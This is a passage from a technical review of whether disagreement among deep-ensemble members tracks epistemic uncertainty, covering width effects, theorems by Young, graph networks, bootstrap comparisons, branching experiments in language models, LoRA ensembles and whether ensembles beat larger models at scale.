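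Kirsch also cites a theory that in infinitely wide networks, every random start leads to the same trained predictions. This is true only if the starting weights add nothing to the network's initial predictions. The models Dern and colleagues studied meet this condition because training starts with every learned weight at zero, and disagreement in those models vanishes as width grows. In Young's linear models, training starts from random weights, and the randomness remains wherever the data cannot correct it. Disagreement in very wide networks therefore depends partly on how engineers set the starting weights.

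### The size of the signal and its ranking power

Although disagreement fell as the networks grew wider, it became slightly better at detecting clothing, with the score rising from 82.4% to 84.8%. Disagreement fell even faster on digits, so the ratio of disagreement on clothing to disagreement on digits rose from about six in the narrowest networks to about eleven in the widest.

Low disagreement can therefore still be useful. As with the singular value ensemble, detection depends on how disagreement ranks the inputs, not on how large it is. Smaller disagreement need not make the ranking noisier, because the sampling error of a variance shrinks along with the variance. The ranking suffers when disagreement shrinks more on the inputs that should stand out than on the others.

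The size of the disagreement matters to anyone who uses a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.15 nats of mutual information would flag a clothing image with average disagreement in the narrowest ensemble, but not in the widest, so an engineer who changed the networks would have to reset it. At every width, the pooled entropy detected clothing slightly better than disagreement did, so it is again unclear whether disagreement adds anything to the pooled prediction.

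In other experiments, disagreement did not reliably rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied the width of the networks and the number of training images. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on few images disagreed very little, although the researchers had expected them to disagree most because such networks can fit the data in many ways. Detection of house numbers fell below 50% for these networks, which means that disagreement tended to be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The same happened with small networks trained on many images, which the researchers could not explain. Large networks trained on many images detected the house numbers well.

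These were simple networks, poorly suited to photographs, but Fellaji and Pennerath also tested ensembles of ResNet-18s, which are better suited to them. When trained on fewer than about a thousand images, the members disagreed about as much on images the ensemble got right as on those it got wrong. Fine-tuning datasets can be that small, although pretraining might change the result.

### Disagreement and the training procedure

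Young gives theoretical reasons why disagreement among ensemble members can fail to reflect their ignorance. One theorem is about models that are trained on many related problems and then have to make a prediction for a new one.

Suppose each problem begins with a hidden coin toss. In region A, the labels are random and independent of the coin. In region B, the label is "yes" with probability 0.9 if the coin landed heads and 0.1 if it landed tails. For the new problem, the model has data only from region A, which gives no information about how the coin landed, so its best prediction for region B is 0.5. Knowing how the coin landed would reduce the entropy of a region B label from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats.

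In an ensemble that represented this uncertainty, half the members would answer 0.9 and half would answer 0.1. But a prediction of 0.5 has the lowest expected loss over many problems, so training moves every member towards it. In ensembles of eight small networks, mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value remained 0.368.

The general theorem makes three assumptions:

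- The model family contains the best possible prediction, and no other prediction has an equally low expected loss.
- With enough training, every random seed leads to that prediction.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded, changes continuously with the predictions, and is zero when the members are identical.

A network trained once on a small dataset does not fit this description, because many settings of its weights may have the same training loss. The theorem applies better to models that are trained on a wide range of problems and then learn a new one from examples in their input.

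The failure in Young's example is also less serious than a confident error shared by all members. When every member answers 0.5, the pooled prediction has the highest possible entropy, so a system that monitored total uncertainty would still flag the input.

Young's other theorem is the formula for linear models given earlier, in which the variance among members is α²‖Px‖², where α² is the variance of the starting weights. It assumes noiseless data and training by gradient descent on the squared error. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with variance τ², the exact Bayesian uncertainty is τ²‖Px‖², so the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value. In Young's experiments, ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

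Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than missing knowledge. This is true of the size of the disagreement, but the factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs in the same order as the Bayesian calculation. The ranking could be wrong if the true weights varied more in some directions than in others, since the starting weights vary equally in all directions. Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the situations that the two theorems describe.

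An ensemble can also count its members' shared error as aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise in the data. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (2025), Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman examine ensembles whose members predict both a number and the amount of noise around it. Suppose the true noise has a variance of 1 and every member's prediction is off by 2. To fit the training data, each member has to predict a noise variance of 5, which is the true variance plus the squared error of 4. The paper demonstrates this on a curve with a section that was nearly free of noise but hard to learn. The ensemble smoothed over that section and estimated high aleatoric uncertainty there, while its members disagreed little.

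### Graph networks

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* provides some of the clearest evidence that networks trained from separate random starts can fail to disagree. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy tested ensembles of five networks on eight datasets, including molecules, scientific papers and road traffic. On classification tasks, ensembling raised the probability of the right answers by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known image studies. On tasks that required predicting a number, the gain was typically about 5%.

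Even these gains came mostly from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. When the researchers combined the ensemble's average prediction with the uncertainty estimate of a single randomly chosen member, the result was almost as good as the full ensemble on two of the three number-prediction tasks they examined.

The worst result was on road traffic, where the networks estimated speeds at unmeasured points. The ensemble's log loss (lower is better) was 2.39, compared with 2.51 for one network. A baseline that gave the same prediction and uncertainty everywhere scored 1.37. A Gaussian process designed for graphs scored 0.98, so better uncertainty estimates were possible.

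The members' weights differed, and averaging them usually produced a network worse than a single member, which suggests that the members lay in different loss basins. Yet their predictions were nearly the same. Escaping a shared basin, which is difficult for fine-tuned ensembles, would not have helped here.

Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to the way these networks work. Each layer combines information from neighbouring nodes, so predictions tend to change gradually across the graph. All members also fit the labels at the training nodes, so they agree there. Two gradual functions that agree at many points have little room to differ in between. If the members fit the training labels exactly, the total variance V over all nodes satisfies

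V ≤ (ρ − E_min)/λ.

Here ρ is an upper limit on the average change in predictions between neighbouring nodes, E_min is the smallest change that would fit the labels, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. Members can disagree substantially only if their predictions change more between neighbours than the labels require, or if parts of the graph are far from any label.

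The bound covers predictions about nodes, not whole graphs such as molecules, and it does not describe how training selects among the functions the bound allows. On the traffic data, a Bayesian network of the same general type scored 1.32, much better than the ensemble. It sampled weights around a single solution instead of restarting from new random weights. So the network design limited disagreement, but how the members were created also mattered.

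### The case for reading disagreement as missing knowledge

Jain and Bates reach a more favourable conclusion by comparing ensembles with the bootstrap, an established statistical method that repeatedly retrains the model with random weights on the training examples. The spread of the resulting predictions estimates how much the model depends on its particular training data. Jain and Bates prove that, as the dataset grows, the ratio of the mutual information calculated from these models to the exact Bayesian value approaches 1.

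They then split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to random seeds. An ordinary deep ensemble varies only the seeds, so it can capture only the second part.

| Task | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ensemble's estimate relative to seed part | Rank correlation between ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
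| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Random seeds accounted for roughly 65% to 83% of the bootstrap estimate. Ordinary ensembles captured most of that share and ranked inputs in much the same order as the bootstrap did. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of a theoretically sound estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The theorem and the experiments do not fit together as well as this suggests. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights describes the data perfectly, that the data can identify that setting, and that the dataset is large. Under those conditions, a perfect training method would find the same solution with every seed, so the seed part would be zero and resampling would account for all of the uncertainty. In the experiments, the seed part was larger than the resampling part on every task, so the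 networks did not behave like the models in the proof. The experiments show that ensembles resemble the bootstrap but do not compare either one with the true uncertainty of a deep network.

The assumptions also explain much of the conflict with Young. In Young's coin example, no amount of data from region A can identify how the coin landed, so Jain and Bates's theorem does not apply. Their result supports using disagreement where the training data contain some relevant information and more of the same data would help. It does not cover gaps that the training data cannot fill, or errors caused by the choice of model.

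### Recovering disagreement from one model

If a wide network averages over different internal parts, separating the parts should bring back some disagreement. Kirsch tried to separate them in one of the digit networks, 64 times as wide as the narrowest, by keeping its weights fixed and learning ten masks, each of which switched on a different selection of units. Training rewarded masks that classified the digits correctly and differed from one another.

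| | Ten separate networks | Ten parts of one network |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, digits | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Mutual information, clothing | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| Detection from mutual information | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Detection from pooled entropy | 85.2% | 83.8% |

The parts of one network disagreed about three quarters as much on clothing as ten separate networks did. But the original network's entropy had a detection score of 84.3%, higher than either score for its parts, so extracting the disagreement did not improve detection. Finding different parts also does not show that the original network was averaging over them, because the method rewarded differences between the masks.

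Kirsch also tested large pretrained image models that average information from different areas of an image before making a prediction. Removing this step gives a separate prediction for each area without new training, and disagreement between these predictions can serve as a measure of uncertainty. On new ImageNet photographs, this measure was better than the original model's entropy at selecting reliable predictions for two ResNet designs, but not for a third related design or for a transformer. Adjusting the original models' confidence on held-out data removed much of the advantage. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising". Predictions can also differ because one area shows a dog and another shows grass, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge.

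Kirsch tested no language models, and neither method transfers to them easily. Next-word language models do not usually average separate predictions at the end, so they have no equivalent step to remove. The masks were learned for a network with about 12 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. The width test also used the same training data at every size, whereas developers usually train larger language models on more data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measured language models directly, found that disagreement captures a growing share of epistemic uncertainty as scale increases.

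## How much disagreement shared training removes

Varied fine-tuning can replace separate pretraining only if models that share a checkpoint still disagree enough. For image classifiers, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that using one checkpoint reduced disagreement by 17% to 27%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a much larger reduction in language models, about 70% when two models shared the first five eighths of their training. However, their models continued pretraining after the split instead of learning a new task.

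### Geometric spread

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement by geometric spread. To pool M predictions geometrically, average the logarithms of the members' probabilities for each answer y, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

q̄(y) = (1/Z) exp[(1/M) Σ log q_m(y)],

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all the answers. Geometric spread is the members' average loss minus the loss of this pooled prediction, where the loss is minus the log of the probability given to the right answer. If the right answer is y, the members' average loss is −(1/M) Σ log q_m(y), and the pool's loss is the same quantity plus log Z. Subtracting leaves

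geometric spread = −log Z.

The spread therefore equals the amount by which pooling reduces the loss. Its formula does not use the correct labels, so researchers can calculate it on unlabelled inputs.

For example, suppose two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Then Z is √(0.9 × 0.5) + √(0.1 × 0.5), or 0.894, and the pooled probability of "yes" is 0.75.

| | Loss if "yes" is right | Loss if "no" is right |
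|---|---|---|
| Member with 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Member with 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Members' average | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Geometric pool, 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Loss recovered by pooling | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Averaging the probabilities themselves would give 0.7. The gain would then depend on the right answer, at 0.04 for "yes" and 0.29 for "no".

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove a general version of this result. For many kinds of loss, an ensemble's expected loss is its members' average bias plus their average variance, minus a diversity term that does not depend on the right answer. Each loss needs its own way of pooling the members' predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby's rule applies to squared error with ordinary averaging, and geometric spread applies to log loss with geometric pooling. Plain error rates have no such rule, because disagreement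 can lower or raise the error rate depending on which answer is right.

### The branching experiment

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. The models had between 0.8 million and 170 million weights, and each trained on 200 bytes of educational web text per weight, or 34 billion bytes for the largest model.

The researchers copied each model after it had trained on 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes of text per weight. The copy, or branch, then trained on the same remaining text as the original but in a different order. They also trained an independent model of each size, with different random starting weights and its own data order throughout. The share of spread that survived is the spread between the original and a branch divided by the spread between the original and the independent model.

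The results approximately follow a power law:

share of spread lost = 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

For the latest branch, the shared fraction is 125/200, or 0.625. Raising this to the power 0.445 gives 0.811, and multiplying by 0.857 gives 0.695, a loss of about 70%.

| Bytes per weight before the split | Shared fraction | Spread lost, from the law | Spread lost, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
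| 1 | 0.5% | 8% | 5–10% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 17% | 12–17% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 34% | 30–34% |
| 125 | 62.5% | 70% | 62–75% |

The law comes from tests on recent web text. The measured ranges cover five model sizes and come from educational text held back from training. A separate fit to that educational text gave nearly the same law.

Sharing the early part of training reduces disagreement disproportionately. Sharing the first eighth removes a third of the spread but saves only about 6% of the compute needed to train a pair. Sharing the first half removes 63% of the spread and saves 25% of the compute. Branching during pretraining is therefore a poor choice if the aim is disagreement. Fine-tuning from one checkpoint is easier to justify, because it saves nearly all the compute of a second pretraining run.

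The branches differed from the original only in data order, while the independent models also had different starting weights. The shared starting weights can't explain much of the reduction in spread, because the earliest branches kept 90% to 95% of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also supports this. In its tests on language models with 300 million weights, changing only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of ensembling, and changing the data order helped slightly more. A new data order seems to be enough to keep most of the spread if the models split early.

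The latest branches kept 25% of their spread in models with 2.7 million weights, rising to 38% in models with 170 million. The law has no term for model size, so it may overstate the reduction in much larger models.

### Weight correlation as a cheap indicator

Measuring spread requires running every member on test text, while comparing the members' weights takes less compute. Fort and colleagues had already compared networks on both weights and predictions. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) used a branching design, copying a parent network at different times and comparing the copies' weights and predictions after training.

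Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correlated all the final weights of the original with those of each branch. The correlation was 0.37 to 0.58 for the earliest branches and rose to 0.94 to 0.97 for the latest, as the spread fell. A developer could use this correlation to check whether a planned ensemble is likely to lack diversity before running it on any text.

The correlation between two models' weights is only a rough guide to how much they disagree. The earliest branches had clearly related weights but disagreed almost as much as independent models. Reordering a network's neurons would also lower the correlation without changing its predictions. The correlation is an even rougher guide for fine-tuned models, since their weights may correlate almost perfectly even when their predictions differ widely.

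### LoRA pairs against independent models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also froze each model after 125 bytes per weight and trained pairs of LoRA members on the remaining text. These pairs had between a quarter and half the spread of full-weight branches from the same point. Under the law, a full-weight branch has about 30% of the spread of independently trained models, which implies roughly 8% to 15% for a LoRA pair. Direct measurements on the educational text gave 9% to 18%.

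The researchers tried three ranks: 8, one eighth of the network's width, and half its width. The table gives each pair's spread as a share of the independent spread.

| Weights in the model | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, one eighth of width | LoRA, half of width | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 10.8% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 24.7% |
| 6.3 million | 11.8% | 11.9% | 11.2% | 28.4% |
| 21 million | 10.5% | 11.5% | 12.3% | 30.7% |
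| 50 million | 10.0% | 11.9% | 13.5% | 31.8% |
| 170 million | 10.2% | 14.4% | 17.9% | 38.3% |

A higher rank made individual members more accurate at every model size. It increased the spread only in the three larger models, and even at the highest rank the spread was less than half that of a full-weight branch. POETS also became more diverse at higher ranks.

The LoRA members disagreed less than the full-weight branches, but at every size and rank, a pooled LoRA pair predicted the text less well than a single full-weight branch. Someone who treated low spread as a sign of small error would therefore have chosen the worse system.

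The comparison does not isolate the effect of low rank, because the LoRA members also used a different optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. The researchers chose the learning rate using the smallest of the five models and did not adjust it for the others.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite pattern in image classification. The researchers fine-tuned 16 members from one checkpoint to recognize skin lesions. LoRA members disagreed more often than fully fine-tuned members. The LoRA ensemble was also more accurate (88.0% against 85.8%) and had a lower calibration error (3.7% against 10.5%).

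Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the fully fine-tuned members in the skin-lesion study also shared a checkpoint, so the result does not show that LoRA matches independent pretraining. The two studies still conflict, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared LoRA with full-weight training from a shared checkpoint and found less spread with LoRA. The amount of further training may explain the difference. Their full-weight branches went through another three eighths of pretraining and had time to move apart. In the skin-lesion study, fully fine-tuned members stayed close to the checkpoint's weights, while each LoRA member added strong new directions that were nearly perpendicular to the other members'. LoRA may therefore increase disagreement in ordinary fine-tuning and reduce it in long continued training. Neither study measured how far a LoRA ensemble fine-tuned on a new task falls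 short of a pretrain ensemble.

### Rewarding disagreement

If shared training removes disagreement, a developer might try to restore it by rewarding members for disagreeing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on branches that split after 125 bytes per weight. The original trained as usual, while the branch minimized

its own loss − 2λ × (its spread from the original),

where λ sets the strength of the reward. At λ = 1, this is equivalent to training the branch to minimize the pair's pooled loss. The results for the model with 2.7 million weights, in bits per byte, were:

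| | Members' average loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary late branch | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Reward, λ = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Reward, λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent models | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The independent models had four times the spread of the ordinary pair, and their members were individually just as good. The strong reward produced two thirds of that spread, but almost entirely by making the branch worse, so the pooled loss barely changed. Across four model sizes, it multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7, and higher member losses cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain. When the researchers averaged probabilities instead of their logarithms, the strong reward made the pooled prediction worse at every size.

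Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that members trained together to minimize the ensemble's loss shift their predictions in opposite directions, and that the added diversity does not carry over to new data. For example, if two members both predict 14, and one moves to 10 and the other to 18, their average is still 14 and their variance rises from 0 to 16, although neither has learned anything. On ImageNet, five ResNet-18s trained together were 62.7% accurate, compared with 68.1% for five trained separately.

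In the branching experiment, only one member received the reward, so the two could not shift together. The branch still moved away from the original, but pooling mostly cancelled the changes. The results fit Wood and colleagues' argument that developers should balance diversity against member quality instead of maximizing diversity. They also fit Abe and colleagues' finding that rewarding disagreement usually harms ensembles of large networks.

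### Where the branching law stops

The law cannot hold for very short fine-tuning. If the shared fraction is 1, the two models are identical and have no spread, but the formula still leaves 14.3% of it. The formula also gives almost the same answer for any short run: models that train separately for the last 1% of training would keep 14.7% of the spread, and models that train separately for the last 0.001% would keep 14.3%. Fine-tuning is often a tiny fraction of a model's total training, which is where the formula is least reliable. The latest branch that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested still had 37.5% of its training left.

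The evidence behind the law is also limited. Each model size had one original and one independent model, so an unusual run would distort all four measurements for that size. The fit leaves out the smallest model, whose earliest branch disagreed with the original slightly more than the independent model did. Checks at intermediate points suggested that the reduction depends on when the models split and how long they train in total, not only on the ratio of the two.

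The branches differ most from fine-tuned ensemble members in that they continued pretraining. Learning a different task from a small dataset could create disagreement that continued pretraining does not.

### Models that learned a new task

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tested this case in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes, using a different random seed each time. They then fine-tuned every checkpoint five times on each of three tasks, giving 50 models per size and task. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows how often two models gave different results on this task. The last column is calculated from the other two.

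| BERT size | Same checkpoint | Different pretraining runs | Disagreement removed by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 7.2% | 10.7% | 33% |
| Small | 7.2% | 10.7% | 33% |
| Medium | 8.0% | 10.7% | 25% |
| Base | 8.5% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Large | 8.6% | 10.1% | 15% |

Sharing a checkpoint removed far less disagreement here than the branching law suggests. Part of the gap comes from using different measures. When two predictions are close, geometric spread grows with the square of the distance between them, while the share of changed answers grows roughly in proportion to that distance. Squaring the ratios in the table, which is a crude conversion, turns reductions of 15% to 33% into roughly 28% to 55%. That is still well below 70%, even though these models shared all of their pretraining.

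Zhong and colleagues also split the variance in whether a model answered correctly into a part due to pretraining seeds and a part due to fine-tuning seeds. The fine-tuning part was two to eight times as large, and the ratio was higher for larger models. In the earlier notation, v was larger than u, the reverse of what Gleave and Irving's explanation requires.

This is the best available evidence for working from one checkpoint, but it comes from small, old models and ordinary test questions. It also measures how much the members disagree, not whether they disagree on the checkpoint's mistakes.

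Repeating Zhong and colleagues' design with current language models would settle how much disagreement a shared checkpoint removes after fine-tuning. Nobody would need to pay for new pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used Delphi, a public family of language models with three separate pretraining runs at each of eleven sizes, from 447 million to 9.7 billion weights. The experiment would have three steps:

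1. Fine-tune each pretraining run several times on a new task, both with LoRA and with all the weights.
2. Vary the length of fine-tuning, to replace the branching law where it fails.
3. Compare the geometric spread among models from one run with the spread among models from different runs.

The more direct test described earlier could also use the same fine-tuned models. It checks whether models from one run disagree with each other on inputs that they usually get wrong but models from another run get right.

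## Whether ensembles or larger models gain more as scale grows

A developer with enough compute for a second pretraining run could train one larger model instead. Abe and colleagues found that a larger network provided the benefits of an ensemble, but they tested small image classifiers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two options in language models, mostly with separately pretrained members. Members disagreed less as the models grew, but their disagreement made up a growing share of the loss that better models could remove. If both trends continue, an ensemble will eventually be the better use of a fixed amount of compute.

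### Visible and invisible uncertainty

Even a perfect model of text would have some loss, because nobody can fully predict the next word. This is the irreducible loss, E. A model's loss above E is its reducible loss, which measures epistemic uncertainty if the model is well calibrated. (Correcting the probabilities of 45 public models lowered their loss by less than 0.34%, so calibration seems to be a minor problem here.)

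Geometric pooling lowers the members' average loss by exactly the geometric spread. Hence

members' average loss − E = spread + (pooled loss − E).

The spread is the part of the members' epistemic uncertainty that can be calculated from their predictions. The last term is the rest, which includes errors due to the models' limited size and to gaps in training data that all members share.

For example, three Delphi models with 9.7 billion weights had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte of recent web text. Pooling them lowered the loss to 0.435. Three members give only about two thirds of the reduction that an unlimited number would, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply the difference by 1.5, which gives a spread of 0.016. If E is 0.317, the reducible loss is 0.129. The spread is about 13% of that, and the other 87% would remain however many members joined the ensemble.

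The visible share depends on E, which is unknown, but the spread does not. The table shows the share recalculated for the smallest and largest Delphi models under different assumptions about E.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Visible share, 447 million weights | Visible share, 9.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.204 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
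| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

In the public model families, the larger models would have the smaller visible share only if E were below 0.144 to 0.204, depending on the family. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put E higher, between 0.260 and 0.334, with a best estimate of 0.317. The upper limit is firm, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base achieved that loss on the same text. The lower limit comes from fitting curves to 28 ensembles and assumes that the visible and invisible parts each follow a power law.

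A second check replaced the unknown true probabilities with a stronger model's predictions. The visible share again rose overall with model size in all five groups. Its level depended on the choice of stronger model, which also makes errors.

### How each part changes with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the spread as a constant times N^−γ and the invisible part as a constant times N^−α, where N is the number of weights in each member. A larger exponent means that the quantity falls faster as N grows. Pythia and DataDecide, like Delphi, are public model families with several pretraining runs at the same size. Each Qwen pair combines models of similar size from two successive generations, so its members also differ in their data and training methods.

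| Models | Spread exponent | Invisible exponent | Projected visible share at 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 web text | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma mixture | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen pairs | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| The researchers' own byte-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

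In the Delphi family, making the models ten times larger reduces the spread to 63% of its original value and the invisible part to 47%. The spread therefore shrinks but makes up a larger share of the reducible loss. The invisible part fell faster than the spread in every family, although the exact exponents are uncertain. For example, Pythia's spread exponent drops from 0.200 to 0.138 if the fit includes its two smallest sizes.

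The projections also give reason for caution, because the central estimates imply that between two thirds and seven eighths of the epistemic uncertainty would remain undetected even at a trillion weights. The bracketed ranges account only for uncertainty about E, not for the risk of extrapolating so far.

Spread changed less with the amount of training data or preceding text. In the byte-level models, it was nearly constant once they had trained on more than 25 bytes per weight. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave the Qwen pairs more preceding text, spread fell sharply over the first 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then changed little up to 32,768 tokens.

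They also sorted tokens by how uncertain a separate model was about them. As Pythia models grew, disagreement fell quickly on the easy tokens and slowly on the hard ones. Total disagreement may fall so slowly because the hard tokens make up a growing share of it.

These results are compatible with earlier reports that disagreement decreases with scale, such as Kirsch's tests of wider networks. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) similarly reported that as image classifiers became wider, separately trained solutions differed less, and pooling them improved accuracy less but calibration more.

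Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found less consistent effects of model size. They measured mutual information, mostly between predictions from one network with different dropout patterns. Mutual information fell slowly with size in vision transformers, with exponents below 0.2. In ResNets with 12 to 60 million weights, it was roughly flat with dropout but rose with a Bayesian training method, so the trend can depend on the method used.

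Rosso and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi-2, a small pretrained language model, and estimated uncertainty over its LoRA weights. The estimate stayed flat as they added fine-tuning data, which they attribute to the far larger amount of pretraining data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues interpret all these measurements as scaling laws for only the part of the uncertainty that the measurements capture. On that interpretation, a flat or falling curve is weak evidence about the models' full epistemic uncertainty.

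### When a pair beats one larger model

Suppose a developer can train either two models with N weights each or one model with 2N weights, all on the same data. The two options have the same total number of weights and need about the same compute. The pair's pooled loss is its members' average loss minus their spread, so the pair wins if

spread > members' average loss − larger model's loss.

In other words, pooling two models has to lower the loss by more than doubling the size of one.

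The scaling laws turn this into a condition on N. Assume that the average loss of a model with N weights is E + aN^−α plus a term that depends only on the data. (Here α describes one model's loss, not the invisible part.) Doubling the size then lowers the loss by

aN^−α − a(2N)^−α = a(1 − 2^−α)N^−α.

Let cN^−γ be the spread of an unlimited ensemble. Two members recover about half of it, so the pair wins if

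½cN^−γ > a(1 − 2^−α)N^−α.

Multiplying both sides by 2N^α/c gives N^(α−γ) > 2a(1 − 2^−α)/c. If α is larger than γ, the left side grows with N without limit, so the pair wins above the threshold

N* = [2a(1 − 2^−α)/c]^(1/(α−γ)).

As an illustration, measure N in billions of weights and let a = 0.2, c = 0.03, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.15:

| Weights per member | Gain from pooling two | Gain from doubling the size |
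|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.0150 | 0.0375 |
| 10 billion | 0.0106 | 0.0188 |
| 100 billion | 0.0075 | 0.0094 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0053 | 0.0047 |

Both gains shrink as models grow, but the gain from doubling model size shrinks faster, so ensembling helps more above about 450 billion weights. This threshold is very sensitive to the inputs because α and γ are close. Raising c by 10% lowers it to 240 billion.

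Holding the data fixed also favours the pair. If fresh data are plentiful, a developer would do better to make the single model about 1.4 times as large and train it on 1.4 times as much data, which uses the same compute as the pair. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that this raises the threshold, to about 640 billion in the example.

This second version compares a pair of models with a single model given twice the compute. With α = 0.3, doubling a single model's compute removes about 10% of its reducible loss. A pair recovers half of the visible part, so it matches that only if the visible part is at least about 20% of the reducible loss. In the Delphi example, the visible share is 9% to 13% on the best estimate of E, which is too low.

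The laws behind the formula can't both hold at every scale. If reducible loss always fell faster than spread, spread would eventually exceed reducible loss, which is impossible because spread is part of it. The threshold is a useful prediction only if the models reach it before the laws stop holding.

### Measured comparisons on text

On ordinary text, most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested had a higher loss, sometimes much higher, than a single model with the same budget. Three byte-level models with 21.4 million weights each had a pooled loss of 0.839 nats per byte. A single model with 50.7 million weights, fewer than the three combined, had a loss of about 0.813 after training on the same amount of data.

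The gap generally narrowed as the models grew, as the formula predicts, and in one DataDecide comparison it closed. Two models with 371 million weights had a pooled loss of 0.5594, lower than the 0.5650 of a single model with 759 million weights trained on the same data. A model with 598 million weights, trained on more data with nearly the same compute as the pair, also had a loss of 0.5594. The researchers took these models from unfinished training schedules, so the comparison does not show the lowest loss each could have reached.

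Estimates of how large the members must be for pairs to consistently outperform a single larger model vary enormously. The predicted threshold is between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion weights per member for Pythia with fixed data, and between 20 and 750 billion for DataDecide with matched compute. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty about E. The lower end of the DataDecide range is a practical model size, but the Pythia range implies that a larger model will remain the better choice for a long time.

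Ensembles did much better on specialized data, including folk tunes in text notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checked mathematics. Spread was often several times higher than on ordinary web text, and many ensembles beat single models with the same budget. These results are some of the best evidence against the claim that one larger model is enough. Abe and colleagues had found that ensembles of image classifiers did no better under distribution shift than their performance on familiar images predicted. An ensemble that did worse than a larger model on ordinary text but better on specialized text would break that pattern, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not run the same test, and some of the specialized text may have been in the models' training data.

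### Training with limited data

The comparisons so far mostly assume that a larger model can make good use of its extra weights. This assumption can fail when developers run out of new text and train on the same text repeatedly, because larger models then overfit more.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* examined this case with only 200 million tokens of web text. The researchers first improved the single models, using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They then trained models of four sizes, up to 1.4 billion weights, and extrapolated the loss to unlimited size. They did the same for ensembles with an unlimited number of members:

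| Method | Estimated lowest loss, nats per token |
|---|---|
| One ever-larger model, usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| One ever-larger model, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Ever more members with 300 million weights | 3.34 |
| The same, with training tuned for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Ever more and ever-larger members | 3.17 |

The first row is the best loss the researchers measured, because those models got worse beyond a certain size. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each beat a loss of 3.43. If the extrapolation is right, no single model trained this way could match that ensemble at any size. But ensembles of models with 150 million weights did not reach 3.43 even in the limit of many members, so members have to be large enough before adding more is worthwhile.

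The best members for a large ensemble were trained with twice as many passes over the data and half the weight decay as the best single models, so each fitted the training text more closely. Combining their predictions cancels some of the resulting errors because the errors differ between members.

A single model can also gain much of an ensemble's benefit. The researchers trained a new model with 300 million weights on the original text and on text generated by an ensemble of eight. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size and 3.32 for the ensemble. This method improves predictions without the need to run eight models, but a single model can't provide a warning through disagreement between members.

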